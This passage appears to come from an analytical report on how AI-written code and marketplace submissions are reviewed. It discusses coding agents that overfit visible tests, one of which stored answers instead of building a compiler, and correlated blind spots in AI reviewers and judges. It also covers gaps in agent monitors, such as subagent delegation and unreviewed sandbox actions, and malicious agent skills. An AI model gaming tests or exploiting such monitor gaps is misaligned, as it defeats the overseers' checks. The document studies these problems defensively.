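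An AI developer could spoil an outside evaluator's test in the same way, even with good intentions. If the developer knew the questions in advance and fixed every failure they exposed, the model's score would improve much more than its behaviour on everything else.

### Optimising for the visible tests

Coding agents often revise their code until it passes the tests they can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether those features worked together, as the instructions required.

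Most agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 points below its visible one, depending on the method used to search for better versions. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the newest models may have smaller gaps.

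In one run, an agent wrote a working compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it contained stored answers instead of a compiler. The search procedure kept the version with the highest visible score and discarded the better program.

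Deliberate cheating of this sort was rare. In a database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. But *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of coding models, warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since a model can make a mistake without trying to game the tests.

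The distinction affects which check is useful. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and that hidden tests added very little. But a judge looking only for cheating would have no reason to flag the database program, whereas the hidden tests exposed its faults.

### Why OpenAI separates its grader from its reviewer

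OpenAI trains its code reviewer separately from the grader for its coding models, partly because a model can learn habits that earn high scores from the grader but make later review worse. Trębacz warns that a single system used for both purposes may fail at both.

We can infer from that warning another benefit of keeping the reviewer out of training. If OpenAI trained its code writer against the same reviewer that engineers use, the writer would gradually learn what that reviewer misses. Engineers would then see clean reviews of code from a writer trained to get them. A reviewer not used in training is more likely to notice what the training reviewer missed.

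The separation is only partial, because OpenAI's code writer and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but Trębacz acknowledges that there is no clean way to measure this directly. OpenAI instead looks at how often authors change their code after a comment. Authors did so after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human-written ones, and OpenAI concluded that the reviewer was still similarly effective. This rate is another proxy, and it covers only problems that the reviewer noticed, so it could stay the same while the model learned to make mistakes that the reviewer misses.

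Google reported in October 2026 that a model mentioned a smaller share of the shortcuts it took when a small training run put direct pressure on its written reasoning (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

### What the remedies cost

Hiding the tests makes it harder to tailor work to them, but it doesn't make up for what they don't measure. The models in METR's study couldn't see the tests, and maintainers still rejected about half of the changes that passed. Secrecy also leaves honest submitters unable to tell what to fix, as Froemling found.

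Secrecy is also hard to maintain. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, because both were public and had probably been in the training data. It recommends privately written tasks with trained human graders, but acknowledges that these take a lot of resources.

Showing agents more of the tests isn't a reliable alternative. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved.

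Replacing a test that submitters have learned helps only temporarily. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that frontier models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

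OpenAI's figures imply that models passed some tasks they shouldn't have been able to solve from the instructions alone. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. The engineers found the tests too lenient on about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes must have come on tasks with other flaws, mostly overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed well or already known the answers.

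Finding these flaws took more than 2,200 individual reviews by engineers. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks in the earlier audit, and five examined each of the 286 that an automated filter had flagged in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI no longer recommends either test. Changing tests also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. If *The Verification Horizon* is right that checks must keep changing as models improve, developers will have to keep reviewing tasks and will keep having trouble comparing models.

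Combining different checks looks more promising. The Qwen team regards automated tests as cheap to run and fairly hard to game, but too narrow. AI judges can assess more of what people want, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Human experts are harder to fool and can assess more than tests can, but there aren't enough of them.

The team added two safeguards to its training. An AI judge removed tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions, and a monitor watched how the agent worked. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same attempts, the total that passed the tests fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone looking only at the test score would have concluded that the safeguards had made the model worse.

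Extra checks can also block more good work. If a submission must pass four checks, and each wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable submissions independently of the others, together they block about 19%. How many more bad submissions the extra checks catch depends on whether the checks miss different problems.

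## Reviewers that make the same mistakes as the submitter

A second reviewer helps only by catching bad submissions that the first one missed. If both overlook the same problems, the second adds little protection, even if it performs well on its own. This is an obvious worry when the same AI model writes and reviews code, because whatever led it to make a mistake may also keep it from noticing the mistake.

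### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of bad submissions, and the platform blocks a submission if either objects. A bad submission gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens with probability $m^2$, so if each reviewer misses 10% of bad submissions, 1% get through.

The correlation $r$ measures how far the reviewers depart from independence. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same submissions. The joint miss rate can't exceed $m$, so the largest possible excess over $m^2$ is $m - m^2$, or $m(1-m)$. The correlation is the actual excess as a share of that maximum, which gives

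$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

If each reviewer misses 10% of bad submissions and the correlation $r$ between their misses is 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. The second reviewer catches 90% of all bad submissions, but only 45% of those that got past the first. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint misses, from 1% with no correlation to 1.9%. If the reviewers miss different shares, $a$ and $b$, the share they both miss is $ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$.

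Very different reviewers can still have correlated misses, because some violations are harder to spot than others. If two reviewers each miss 2% of obvious violations and 18% of subtle ones, and both kinds are equally common, their misses correlate at about 0.07 although neither influences the other.

### A person and a classifier

Anthropic's seeded test of 1,053 testers lets us measure the overlap between the dangerous commands a person catches and those a machine catches. Anthropic reported how many each caught in total and how many each caught alone, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

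| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester's and the classifier's misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (910 × 116 / 1,053). They both missed 110, a correlation of only about 0.09. Yet adding the tester to the classifier raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

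Adding testers to the classifier helped little, mainly because the testers caught so few commands. If their misses had been fully independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, and the pair's catch rate would have been 90.5% instead of 89.6%. The overlap accounts for about ten of the commands the pair missed. Equally inattentive testers would have missed the other 100 even if their misses were independent. A person who caught 80% of such commands, with the same correlation, would bring the pair to about 97%. The benefit also depends on who is already reviewing. Adding the classifier to a tester working alone raises the catch rate from 13.6% to the same 89.6%.

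### When the writer and reviewer are the same model

OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer share an underlying model, so the reviewer is much more closely related to the writer than a human reviewer would be. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that training should make the reviewer treat code the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

In results Trębacz published in December 2025, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and authors acted on those comments somewhat less often than on comments about human-written code. OpenAI also ran a controlled study using bugs that an earlier reviewer had flagged in the company's own code and people had confirmed. It gave a newer reviewer different amounts of computation and measured how many of these bugs it found. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large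 share of the serious bugs. But it consistently found a smaller share of the bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster as it was given less computation.

OpenAI still concluded that oversight was "not being meaningfully weakened", mainly because the two edit rates were fairly close. It also argued that checking is easier than writing because a reviewer needs to find only one fault rather than a complete solution. OpenAI had seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests the reviewer was preventing some mistakes.

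The lower recall on AI-written code could come from blind spots that the writer and reviewer share. But the writer may also have fixed its easier bugs before submitting, leaving harder ones for any reviewer to find. OpenAI suggests that one kind of code may be harder to check than the other. Testing a reviewer from another company could help separate these explanations. If its recall fell just as much on AI-written code, the bugs would probably be harder in general. Otherwise, a shared blind spot would be more likely.

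The test set is poorly suited to finding shared blind spots because it contains only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer flagged and a person confirmed. It leaves out any bug the earlier model missed, so recall on all bugs could be much lower. Trębacz acknowledges that the set covers only known issues and can't show whether new findings are correct.

Review can still be useful when the reviewer and submitter share a model. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a logic solver had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, which shows that a model can write flaws it is able to recognise in review. The request mentioned security, though, and a general review might have found fewer flaws.

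How a developer asks for the review also affects its accuracy. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code and computer-use tasks. The models judged actions either in a fresh conversation or in one where the action appeared as something they had just done. In the coding test, ratings from a fresh conversation separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When a model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, the score fell to 0.89. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch containing a planted security flaw when the patch appeared as their own earlier work.

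Reviewing the code in a fresh conversation largely avoids this bias, but telling the model who wrote it makes little difference. The bias was much weaker when models judged someone else's work, even if the conversation presented that work as the model's own. A seeded test that uses mistakes the system didn't make could therefore make a self-reviewing system look more reliable than it is.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

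The broadest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

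The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It isn't the $r$ in the joint-miss formula, because a second reviewer's value depends on how often both are wrong. But shared wrong answers matter when one model grades another's work, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. They also found that judges underestimated stronger models, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong.

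Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but their agreement was only about two percentage points higher in the 71-model set and seven points higher in the larger one. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

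Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similarity between models affects judging. Their measure starts from how often two models would match by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, this similarity equals $r$. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option.

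In "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight", nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured accuracy and similarity between models on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good too. After accounting for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

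Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as developers rely on them more. The study shows only a correlation, though, and it used multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from checking a pull request or a shell command.

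### Do models still favour their own work?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of this, covers eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so a strong model isn't penalised for correctly ranking its own good answers highly.

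All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias was about half as large when the models judged simulated conversations with patients. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions, so hiding names is not an effective remedy. Ansari and colleagues think the models may be responding to familiar style or preferred kinds of evidence.

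Using a reviewer from the same model family probably doesn't solve the problem either. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although that average includes models ranking their own answers.

A preference in rankings doesn't necessarily lead to false approvals. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower marks, probably because it was a stricter marker. With a fixed pass mark, it might have rejected more of its own answers than another judge would. Doctors' reviews were incomplete, so the study can't show how often the bias led a judge to prefer a medically worse answer.

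### A reviewer from another company

Choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't reliably make its mistakes independent of the submitter's. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs with known answers, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

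By the joint-miss formula, if two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, both are wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Across six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google, so using models from different companies made no visible difference in this test.

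Adding more judges runs into the same limit. The average of $k$ votes with correlation $r$ is only as stable as the average of

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent votes. With $r$ at 0.56, three judges are worth about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicted fewer than one.

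The best single model matched the panel on that test and beat it on two others. Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes. However, the "correct" answer was the one most of 100 annotators had chosen, and the sample was chosen to include questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

Using different reviewers may help more when the task is finding bugs, because each can notice different things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Repeated reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by models from different companies.

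GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, though, since its single review also found 64 errors. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. Even in the mixed pair, the two models' misses were correlated, at about 0.31. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65.

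Song's headline comparison also used one of the more favourable combinations of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30–43%. An automatic matcher determined which findings counted, and nobody checked its output by hand. The results support trying an outside reviewer for this kind of work, but they don't show whether mixed pairs did better because the second model was different or because it was more capable.

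### What a weaker reviewer costs

Hossain and colleagues found one combination with nearly independent errors. The errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average correlation of 0.07. But the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. Applying the formula to these averages gives a rough comparison.

| Second model, added to one that is wrong 8% of the time | Both wrong | The two disagree |
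|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (8% wrong, correlation 0.56) | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| A smaller open-weight model (34% wrong, correlation 0.07) | 3.6% | 35% |

The weaker model leaves fewer shared errors but more than five times as many disagreements to settle. Sending them all to human reviewers could easily overload those reviewers. Letting a majority of models decide avoids that workload but may lose the benefit of the added independence. On the 400 pairs, a majority of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11. On another 300 pairs, which were harder for the leading models, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%. These samples are small, but they suggest that a platform should test a combination of models on its own work before relying on it.

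A weaker reviewer can do more damage by editing the work than by just objecting to it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review their own and each other's drafts. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, either the original or a revised one.

| Writer | Correct without review | After Claude's review | After Codex's review |
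|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Codex got most of the available improvement from reviewing its own drafts. Claude's review solved six more problems, a difference that could be chance. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three of the ten wrong ones but broke 13 of the 106 correct ones, about 12%. At those rates, review would help only if more than 29% of drafts were wrong, and only about 9% of Claude's were.

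Review also cost more than using the better writer alone. A Codex draft with a Claude review cost $0.44 per problem, while Claude's unreviewed drafts cost $0.23 and were slightly more accurate. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs changing, since the instructions they gave it may have encouraged needless rewriting. A reviewer that could only comment or block wouldn't break working code, though its mistaken objections would still take up time.

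Some misses can be fixed without a different model. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting. In 16 of those reviews, it described the actual defect but may have treated the behaviour in question as outside the task's requirements. A pipeline that recorded only the approval would lose these descriptions. Forwarding the reviewer's concerns to someone who knew the requirements could catch some of these defects.

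## Gaps between stages: what changes after approval

Even two reviewers who never make the same mistake can judge only what they are shown. An approval covers one version of a submission, in one setting, at one time. Users may later get something different, so they can end up with spyware even if the reviewer was right about the version it saw.

A gap in time occurs when a submission changes after approval. A gap in scope occurs when no stage checks some part of a submission or some kind of action. A gap in responsibility occurs when each stage relies on another to do the checking. These categories are an inference rather than established terms, and several cases fit more than one.

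### Apps that change after approval

Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for changing after review. That is about 3.5 times the 2024 figure of just over 17,000, which comes from Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025). Submissions grew by only 18%, so the growth in submissions doesn't explain the rise in removals.

A change in categories might explain the increase. For 2024, Apple listed another 37,000 apps that it had removed for fraudulent activity in general, but it has no such entry for 2025. If Apple combined the two groups in 2025, and they didn't overlap in 2024, the fair comparison is between 54,000 apps in 2024 and 59,000 in 2025, an increase of about 9%.

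Earlier figures are even harder to compare. Apple's *App Store stopped nearly $1.5 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2021* (2022) reports the highest, over 155,000 removals. The next two years' counts may include apps that never reached a user, because Apple's *App Store stopped more than $2 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2022* (2023) counts apps "blocked or removed" and its *App Store stopped over $7 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2024) counts apps "removed or rejected".

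| Year | Apps counted for bait-and-switch | What Apple did with them | Rejected at review for hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 155,000 | Removed | Over 34,500 |
| 2022 | Nearly 24,000 | Blocked or removed | Nearly 29,000 |
| 2023 | 40,000 | Removed or rejected | Over 38,000 |
| 2024 | Over 17,000 | Removed | Over 43,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly 59,000 | Removed | Over 22,000 |

The last column counts submissions that Apple rejected before approval. Apple made about 2.5 of these rejections for each removal after approval in 2024, but fewer than 0.4 in 2025. Fraudsters may have moved the harmful part out of the app they submit, reviewers may have missed more, or Apple may have searched the store harder. The possible change in categories makes this comparison less reliable too.

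In October 2026 Apple added a guideline specifically for bait-and-switch apps, numbered 2.5.19. Apple's notice *Strengthening App Review Guidelines against nonconsensual intimate imagery and bait-and-switch apps* says that the rule clarifies a longstanding ban on apps that misrepresent themselves during review and then change, for example by adding features missing from the submitted version. Apple can remove the app and expel its developer. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, dates the change to 16 October and regards it as largely a restatement. That seems right, because the guidelines in force in April already banned hidden, dormant or undocumented features, and developers who broke that rule could lose their accounts. The new wording may deter some developers, but it doesn't help anyone notice when an app changes after approval.

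Friedman argues that a one-time review can't establish what an app will do, because many apps load content, features and settings from servers the developer controls. The developer can therefore change the app's behaviour without changing the software on the phone. Apple tells developers to keep those servers running during review, so the reviewer sees whatever the server sends that day. Honest developers presumably use the same mechanism to update prices or switch off a broken feature, so Apple could hardly ban it.

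Google puts more emphasis on checks after approval. It rechecks published apps on Google Play, and Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android, scans over 350 billion apps a day, counting each phone's copies separately. Google reports that in 2025 Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store. It doesn't report how many apps inside the store turned bad after approval, so there is no figure to compare with Apple's 59,000.

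### Browser extensions that became spyware

Extensions add functions to a web browser, and the browser usually installs their updates without asking. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that a group it named ShadyPanda had published extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores over seven years and turned some into spyware through updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* attributes more than 4 million of the 4.3 million affected users to five Edge extensions, including WeTab, which had 3 million installs. The extensions could record every address a user visited, every search and every mouse click, according to Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked*. The true number of victims may be lower, because the attackers might have inflated the download counts (The Hacker News, 2025).

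Koi blamed the stores for reviewing extensions at submission and not watching them afterwards, but that may be too simple. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* also covers action against extensions that break the rules. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, attributes longer waits to a surge of both new extensions and updates, which implies that Google reviews updates too. If it did so at the time, either the harmful updates passed a review or the harmful behaviour came from outside the files under review. A harmful update that passed review would be an ordinary false approval, which a more careful review might have prevented. If the behaviour came from outside the files, reviewing them more carefully would not have been enough.

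Both companies removed the extensions after Koi published its findings. Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that it acts when it becomes aware of violations, which fits Koi's complaint that somebody else had to find them. In August 2026 Bay announced changes including faster reviews and new publication limits, but Bay presents these as a response to volume, and they weren't a direct response to extensions that change after approval.

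Closer inspection could have found the data-collection code in a July 2026 case, whereas it can't find content that a server sends after approval. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that version 7.0.18 of ModHeader, an extension with over 1.6 million downloads, contained a component for collecting the addresses of sites that users visited. The component was switched off by default, so a reviewer who ran the extension would have seen no data leaving the browser. But the code, the encryption key and the upload schedule were all in the files. The download figure is an upper limit on the number of people exposed, and doesn't show how many had their data taken.

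Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader from their stores, but existing copies stayed in people's browsers, and SC Media urged organisations to find and delete them. Removing an extension from a store may therefore do nothing for people who have already installed it.

### Skills for AI agents

The newest marketplaces distribute skills, which are written instructions that teach an AI agent to do a task. A skill may direct the agent to run commands, use the network or handle passwords. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of skills on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, and that most of the skills available in June had been created within the same two months.

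ClawHub's best-documented failure happened before that growth. Koi began auditing the marketplace in late January 2026, and by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. A person needed a single instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

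These skills didn't have to change after approval because almost nothing prevented attackers from publishing them as they were. The problem is closer to a gap in responsibility. A user who finds a popular skill in an official marketplace might reasonably assume that someone has examined it, and the attackers encouraged this assumption by inflating download counts and ratings. The inflated download counts also make it hard to tell how many people the skills harmed.

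One of the twelve accounts published 677 of the 1,184 skills. A limit of ten skills per new account would have cut their total to at most 120, without anyone reading a file. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but for each one they would have had to start earlier or wait another week.

The number of skills that start harmless and later become malicious is unknown. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, but it counted each skill once, however many versions it had. The total therefore doesn't show how many were malicious from the start and how many became malicious in a later version.

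*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes several kinds of check that ClawHub was showing users by late June. VirusTotal looks for known malware. SkillSpector, a scanner for agent skills, more often found problems such as overly broad instructions, unclear permission limits and exposed credentials. An AI model also judged five aspects of each skill and labelled them "OK", "Note" or "Concern". Among software engineering skills, the aspect that most often received an "OK" was how the skill is installed, at 68%. A malware scan alone would not have examined much of this, because an instruction can be dangerous without containing malicious code.

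More checks did not make the verdicts reliable. *After the Party* compared scanners with a reference standard that included human judgements, and estimated that they caught between about 22% and 61% of the skills they should have flagged. A scan at publication also has the same limit as app review. If a skill tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, whoever controls that page can change what the agent does without editing the skill. This last point is an inference from how skills work, and these figures don't measure how often it happens.

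### Permissions that outlast the decision

Users of coding agents create a gap when they grant standing permissions, which approve all future commands of some kind. The user writes the rule with one command in mind, but it then covers commands that nobody has looked at.

About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had such a rule by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" approves programs that haven't been written yet. Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything.

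It isn't clear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, they add up to 48%, which is nearly all of the 49.5% who wrote a rule. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users wrote one that disabled review. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

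Auto mode suspends the broad rules while it is running, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Newer checks in auto mode also consider the conditions under which a command will run. The classifier receives information about whether an upload destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code, and about which unsaved changes could be lost before the agent runs a command that might discard them. A command that was routine when a rule was written can be destructive later, and a rule based only on the command doesn't account for that change.

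By design, Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex does not check actions inside the sandbox, which are the great majority. Trębacz and colleagues report an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, but most of those approvals involved no examination. They acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions might act inside the sandbox without being reviewed.

For those actions, the sandbox is the safeguard. By default it lets the agent edit files only in a designated folder and blocks network access, so an unreviewed action can damage the project but can't send its contents to an outsider. This protection weakens once the work leaves the sandbox. If the agent writes faulty code there and the team later merges it, Auto-review hasn't checked that code, and only the code review can catch the faults before the merge. A team that knows Codex runs with "Auto-review" could easily assume the code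 has already been checked.

Users can also weaken the boundary by setting standing permissions. One setting that Trębacz and colleagues found inside OpenAI always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its approvals and sandbox switched off. Approving that command therefore also approved everything the second agent might do.

### When one agent instructs another

Agents now often divide a task by starting subagents that each do a part, which makes it harder to tell what the user authorised. Auto mode's classifier judges an action against the user's messages, but a subagent's instructions come from the agent that started it. Those instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so to a classifier that watches only the subagent, they look like they came from a person.

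Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow test run faster, and the agent tells a subagent to delete the old test databases. If the first agent tried to delete them itself, its classifier could detect that the user never mentioned deletion. But the subagent's classifier treats the first agent as the user, so the deletion appears to be what the user requested. Both classifiers could apply their rules correctly and still allow the deletion.

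Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when an agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare it with what the person wrote. The classifier can block the delegation at this point. As the subagent works, its actions go through the usual filter and slower pass.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier runs a second check on the subagent's full history of actions. This is because a harmless instruction can lead to harmful work if the subagent reads a web page or file containing an attacker's instructions. If the classifier finds a problem, it passes the results to the agent that delegated the task with a security warning attached.

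The return check is weaker because it only warns. By then the subagent has already acted, so rejecting its results wouldn't restore a deleted file, and rejecting them over a false alarm would waste hours of work. But a warning protects the user only if the first agent heeds it. That agent's training rewarded finishing tasks, so it may ignore the warning and accept results that look like a finished part of the task.

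Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these two checks. The delegation check probably shares the classifier's main weakness, reading too much into what the user said. A mistake in the delegation check could also do more damage than a mistake about one command, because the approved instruction serves as the authorisation for everything the subagent does.

Longer chains could make this worse. If a subagent starts another subagent, and the check compares the new instruction only with the previous one, each step might widen the task slightly and look acceptable by itself. If each handoff had a hypothetical 2% chance of widening the task and passing the check, the chance of this happening at least once in five handoffs would be almost 10%. Passing the person's original words down the chain would let every check use the same standard. It is not clear from Anthropic's description whether auto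 mode does this.

Developers often build apps with components that other companies wrote, and Apple holds the developer responsible for all of them, including advertising and analytics code. This rule establishes whom to punish, but the developer may know no more about a component than Apple does. Auto mode's delegation check instead requires a review of the handoff, without assigning blame.

### What the repairs cost and cover

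Platforms can review every change, restrict what may change, or keep checking after approval. The comparison below is an inference from the cases above.

| Repair | What the cost depends on | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every change | The number of changes | New versions of an app, extension or skill | Changes on a server, or in the setting where a command runs |
| Restrict what may change | How much honest submitters need the freedom | Anything the restriction physically prevents | Harm within the permitted limits |
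| Keep checking after approval | The number of live items and how often each is checked | Changes of any origin, if the check can see them | Harm before the next check, and anything the checker can't recognise |

Apple reviews every change, even bug fixes. Friedman would let developers with a good record publish updates at once and have Apple review them afterwards. Trust would attach to the developer, not the app, and would lapse if the app changed owners, since buyers have turned popular extensions malicious. But a patient fraudster can also build up a good record, as ShadyPanda did.

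Checking after approval can take more work than it first appears, because the work grows with the total number of items in the store, not just with new submissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, cites counts for one of them of 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. If those counts are comparable, about 1,900 skills arrived each day. Rechecking every skill once a week would mean more than 10,000 checks a day, over five times as many, and that number would keep rising even if the rate of new submissions levelled off.

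The time between checks determines how long a harmful change stays live. If checks come every $T$ days, a change waits $T/2$ days on average for the next one. Each time a check misses it, it survives another $T$ days. If every check independently has recall $r$, there are on average $(1-r)/r$ misses before it is caught, so

$$\text{average days live} = \frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-r}{r} = T\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

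With weekly checks, the best recall in *After the Party*, 61%, gives about 8 days, and the worst, 22%, gives about 29.

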